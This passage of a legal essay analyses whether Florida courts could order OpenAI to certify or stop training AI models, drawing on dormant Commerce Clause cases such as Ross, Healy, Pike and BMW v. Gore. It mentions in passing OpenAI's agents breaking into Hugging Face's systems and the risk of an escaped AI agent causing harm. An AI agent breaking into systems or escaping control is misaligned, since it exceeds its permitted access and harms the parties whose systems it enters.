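However, a court needs jurisdiction over each claim, and OpenAI may be able to contest jurisdiction over some of them. In 2017 the Supreme Court held that a California court could not hear claims against the drugmaker Bristol-Myers Squibb from people who had bought and taken its blood thinner in other states, even though the company sold a lot of it in California. By that reasoning, a Florida court can hear claims about what ChatGPT told Floridians, but OpenAI can argue that claims about its agents' break-in at Hugging Face are unrelated to its Florida customers.

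Executives have a better chance of being dismissed from a case entirely. Character.AI's two founders argued that they had no connection to Florida, according to Mealey's *Individual Defendants Push Jurisdiction Flaws In AI Product Liability Suit* (2025). Altman can make much the same argument.

A court with personal jurisdiction over a defendant can order him to act in another state. For example, a Florida divorce court can order a husband to sign over a cabin in Georgia and jail him if he refuses. So order B would not be invalid merely because OpenAI trains the model in California. But besides personal jurisdiction, the judge would need a law that Florida may apply to that training.

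In *Phillips Petroleum v. Shutts* (1985), about 28,000 people who were owed gas royalties sued an oil company in Kansas, and the Kansas courts applied Kansas law to all of their claims. The Supreme Court held that the Kansas courts could hear the whole case but could not apply Kansas law to every claim, because about 97% of the plaintiffs had no apparent connection to the state.

### From beer prices to pork

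Companies used to have a powerful argument against any state law that affected business elsewhere. In *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), the Supreme Court struck down a Connecticut law that required beer companies to affirm that their prices there were no higher than in neighboring states. The Court announced a broad rule, quoted in Vanderbilt Law School's *HAL 9000 Among the Several States*, that a state could not apply its statute to "commerce that takes place wholly outside of the State's borders", even if that commerce had effects inside the state. The Court also told judges to consider a law's practical effect, including what would happen if many states passed similar ones. Most rules for a national product affect business in other states, so companies used *Healy* against laws on subjects as varied as fuel and bottle labels.

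*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) greatly weakened that argument. California voters had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of pigs kept in pens too small to turn around in. The state imports almost all of its pork, so most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. Farmers' groups challenging the law estimated that compliance would raise farm production costs by 9.2%, according to the opinions collected in Barnett and Blackman (2023), *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. They argued that California was in effect controlling farms in other states.

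All nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is almost automatically invalid if its practical effect is to control commerce in other states. Justice Gorsuch, writing for the majority, treated *Healy* and two earlier cases on milk and liquor prices as decisions against protectionism, because the state in each case had tried to take a price advantage away from outside sellers. California's pork law, by contrast, treated farmers in every state alike.

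Order A resembles the pork law. It regulates an offer to someone in Florida, and OpenAI violates it only by making that offer. If the evaluator's demands lead OpenAI to train its models differently in California, that change is a side effect, just as bigger pens in Iowa are a side effect of the pork law. Order A also does not look protectionist, because Florida has no frontier developer to protect.

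Order B regulates the training itself, where more of the old rule still applies. Gorsuch distinguished *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), in which the Court had struck down an Illinois law that let the state block takeovers of certain companies, potentially even if none of the shareholders lived in Illinois. He described that law as directly regulating transactions elsewhere by people with no connection to the state. In a footnote quoted in the American Innovators Network's industry memo *State AI Regulation Under the DCC* (2025), he suggested that such a law might test "the territorial limits of state authority" even if it raised no Commerce Clause question. OpenAI's connections to Florida weaken the comparison, although a training run in California has no connection to the state.

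Paul Mezzina, an appellate lawyer, used pig farming to explain the distinction in *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, a panel hosted by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). California may ban the sale of pork from badly kept pigs. He thinks the state would face serious constitutional questions if it instead outlawed *raising* pigs that way whenever the meat later reached California.

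The difference matters to a farmer who objects, although one who wanted to comply would rebuild the same barn under either law. The objecting farmer can respond to a sales ban by keeping his barn and selling in the other 49 states, but under the second law he might become an offender because of where a wholesaler later sent his pork.

After *Ross*, a federal court set a similar limit on state regulation of drug prices. Minnesota had banned excessive price increases on generic drugs that reached consumers in the state, even if the manufacturer had sold them to a wholesaler outside it. Judge Patrick Schiltz found the manufacturers' challenge "highly likely to succeed", according to American Experiment's *Federal judge halts Minnesota AG Ellison from enforcing new prescription drug price control law*. His order, reproduced in Justia's *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Ellison*, stopped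 the state from applying the law to sales outside Minnesota. An appeals court upheld the order in 2025.

Florida could answer that the drug law concerned prices, where *Healy* is still strongest. But order B reaches further than Minnesota's law, which covered drugs that ended up with Minnesotans. Order B would apply even to a model that OpenAI never released to anyone.

Florida's best argument for order B is that dangerous work can do damage across a border. In 1907 the Supreme Court held that Georgia could stop two Tennessee copper smelters from sending over fumes that were destroying its forests. An escaped AI agent could also do harm far from the company that was testing it. But the fumes had already reached Georgia, and the Supreme Court decided that dispute itself instead of leaving it to a Georgia judge applying Georgia law. Florida would have to show that OpenAI's agents had harmed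 people in the state or were about to. Even then, an order against letting test agents reach computers in Florida would be much easier to defend than a ban on training.

Limits on a state's reach could also come from parts of the Constitution other than the dormant Commerce Clause. Justice Brett Kavanaugh listed the Import-Export, Privileges and Immunities, and Full Faith and Credit Clauses in his *Ross* opinion, according to the Federalist Society. William Jay, another lawyer on the a16z panel, pointed to due process. He said that if Idaho fined a Virginian for eating smelly cheese in England, the fine would be invalid because Idaho has no connection to the trip.

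### Weighing the burden against the benefit

An even-handed law can still fail the *Pike* test if it burdens interstate commerce far more than it helps the state. In *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), Arizona ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state. The grower already packed them just across the border in California and would have had to build a $200,000 plant, mainly so that the boxes would identify the melons as Arizona's. The Supreme Court struck down the order.

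The official summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) shows how the justices split over this test. Gorsuch, Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett thought judges had no way to weigh farmers' money against voters' moral objections to cruelty. The other six thought judges could. Five justices, including Barrett, also thought the farmers had plausibly described a substantial burden. The farmers still lost because Barrett refused to weigh that burden, while Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan were willing to weigh burdens but didn't see a substantial one. Mezzina noted that lower courts can't easily tell which of these views binds them.

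Florida should find its benefits easier to defend than California's, because it claims to protect people's safety, which judges are used to weighing. But in 1981 the Supreme Court struck down Iowa's ban on certain 65-foot trucks after finding little evidence that they were more dangerous than the shorter ones Iowa allowed. Florida would need evidence that certification catches dangerous models, and specifying what the evaluator will test would help.

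Order A would probably survive. Its burden is mostly the cost of certification, or of lost sales in a state with about one-fifteenth of the country's people. Those costs are significant for OpenAI, but *Ross* makes it hard to argue that a company has a constitutional right to sell its product on its preferred terms.

Order B would deny new models to customers everywhere. Florida would have trouble counting all of the safety benefits in its favor, because in *Edgar* the Court held that Illinois had no legitimate interest in protecting nonresident shareholders. A judge could therefore weigh the whole country's loss against only Florida's share of the gain. Florida can reply that a large enough catastrophe would kill enough Floridians to justify the order on that basis alone. This is a serious argument, but it depends on the probability of such a catastrophe, and the injunction is already hard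 to win because that probability is unknown.

### Punishing what another state allows

In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court limited a state's power to punish a company for its conduct across the country. Ira Gore, an Alabama doctor, bought a new BMW and later learned that the company had repainted it before the sale. BMW did not disclose repairs that cost 3% of a car's price or less, a policy that was legal in many states. Gore's lawyers showed that BMW had sold 983 repainted cars nationwide, but only 14 of them in Alabama. The jury awarded him $4,000 for the car's lost value and $4 million to punish BMW.

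Alabama's supreme court cut the punitive award to $2 million, and the US Supreme Court found even that grossly excessive. It held that a state may not punish a company in order to change its lawful conduct in other states. Alabama could enforce its own disclosure policy for cars sold there, but could not impose it on the nation. The Court added that a state exercises its power through a jury's verdict as much as through a statute. OpenAI can therefore raise the same objection to a judge's order.

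*Gore* poses little threat to order A. If OpenAI ignored the order and offered an uncertified model to 100,000 Floridians, the state could seek penalties for those offers, but it could not count the millions of Americans elsewhere who received the same model. The same limit applies to the FDUTPA penalties Florida wants for ChatGPT's past conduct, so the number of users in Florida matters a great deal.

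Order B is close to what *Gore* forbids. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish and follow safety plans, but it lets them train models without outside certification. If Florida fined OpenAI for doing so, it would be punishing conduct that California's legislature chose to allow.

Florida can object that not everything OpenAI did in California was lawful. California itself has sued over the break-ins. But in 2003 the Supreme Court extended the principle, saying that a state generally has no legitimate concern in imposing punitive damages for *unlawful* acts outside its borders either. California can punish OpenAI for what it does at home, and an order like B from a California judge would raise few of these problems. (Engineers in San Francisco can also train a model on chips in Texas, which would give Texas some claim to regulate the work too.)

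*Gore* concerned punitive damages, and an injunction is meant to prevent harm rather than punish. Florida could use that difference to defend order B, but the defense is weak because the order would work only through the threat of contempt penalties, and its whole purpose would be to change what OpenAI does in California.

### Leaving Florida

OpenAI could comply with order A without getting a certificate. It could keep offering Floridians its older models, block the new one for accounts and internet addresses in the state, or leave Florida entirely. In *Ross*, four justices said the farmers could comply with California's law, keep a separate supply of pork for the state, or withdraw from its market.

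Courts used to doubt that an online company could adjust its product for each state. In 1997 a federal judge blocked a New York law on indecent material online because publishers could not tell which visitors were New Yorkers, so the law would have governed what everyone saw. The Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* argues that this premise is out of date because companies can now locate users and adjust their products state by state.

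xAI has recently shown that this works for AI. When Minnesota banned tools that undress people in photographs, the company disabled that ability in its Grok chatbot for users in the state, according to Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*. It also reported moderating over 10% more of Minnesotans' image-editing requests. xAI had already sued to block the law in late July, days before it took effect. In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office argued that any financial harm appeared minor because the company could adjust its tool. A federal judge refused to block the law in September without deciding whether it violates the First Amendment, and xAI appealed.

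Location checks are imperfect. Someone in Miami can use software that makes him appear to be in Atlanta, and a Georgian on vacation in Orlando might lose access for a week. A sensible version of order A would require only reasonable efforts to keep the model out of Florida, so that OpenAI wouldn't be in contempt because one determined user got around the checks.

Order A's effects are harder to confine to Florida if a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. The company can't recall them from Florida or control who copies them, so it might have to withhold the model from everyone. The order would then burden the whole country, which would make a *Pike* challenge much stronger. The judge could avoid this by limiting the order to models that OpenAI runs on its own computers or sells directly to Floridians.

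OpenAI could close every account in Florida and still be in contempt of order B for training a model in San Francisco. The order therefore could not be justified as a condition of doing business in Florida, which is the best justification a state has for rules that affect outsiders.

### The dispute over state AI laws

Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, argues that many state proposals are vulnerable under the Commerce Clause. Its paper *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* contends that rules on model development impose nationwide costs that substantially outweigh their local benefits, and leave developers few ways to reduce those costs. The paper proposes that states instead regulate harmful uses of AI within their borders.

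Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, gives the best reason to distinguish AI models from pork. He points out in the Yale Journal on Regulation that a farmer can build separate pens for California, but training a second frontier model for one state could cost a billion dollars. No developer could afford 50 training runs. If one state dictates how a company trains its model, people in every other state get that model too.

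Frazier is right about order B and about any law that prescribes a training method. His argument is much weaker against order A, because a company can refuse certification and sell its existing model in other states. Many safety rules don't require retraining either. A developer can add a filter, a warning or an age check for one state's users at a small fraction of the cost of a new model.

In *The Obstruction Doctrine* (2026), published by the Cato Institute, Frazier goes further and proposes a principle against state laws that obstruct national access to technologies such as AI. He finds it in more than a century of Supreme Court decisions, though he acknowledges that it "has operated without a name". He also says that such laws violate "the spirit of the Constitution", which is a weaker claim than saying they violate one of its clauses. A judge who adopted the principle would have to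 explain why it didn't protect the pork farmers, whose product was also sold in a national market.

*HAL 9000 Among the Several States* argues that a patchwork of AI laws would fail *Pike* because together they could nearly halt AI development. But judges usually review one law at a time, and the reading of *Healy* under which they would consider the effect of every state passing a similar law is now much less secure. The three frontier laws also barely conflict.

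Scholars who favor more state authority mostly start from the user's location. In *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, the law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eugene Volokh defend their view that the validity of a state internet law should depend partly on whether a service can tell where its users are. The Harvard Law Review essay applies similar reasoning to AI and finds little evidence that existing state AI laws are protectionist or clearly excessive.

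That is the better reading of *Ross* for chatbots and other services. It doesn't settle whether states may impose rules on training, because knowing that a user is in Tampa doesn't help a company build a separate model for him. The essay also goes too far in claiming that state AI laws do not purport to regulate conduct wholly outside the state. The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* complains, with some justification, that the debate over federal preemption has distracted people from this question.

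Even the lawyers on the a16z panel were more cautious than their host. Jay worried about laws that bar a company from deploying a model anywhere until it has filed papers with one state, calling them "the camel's nose into the tent". Allon Kedem replied that a state's courts might avoid the problem by interpreting such a law to apply only within the state. New York's final RAISE Act largely removes Jay's concern, because its registration rule covers only activity in New York. The concern is also weaker for California, because most of the leading developers it regulates are based there.

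Courts have not yet resolved the dispute. xAI's challenge to Colorado's AI law included a claim that the state was regulating outsiders and burdening interstate commerce, according to Jenner & Block, but the state has since rewritten the law. Trump's executive order had directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws on interstate commerce grounds, but when the department joined xAI's case, its own complaint didn't mention interstate effects, Jenner & Block noted.
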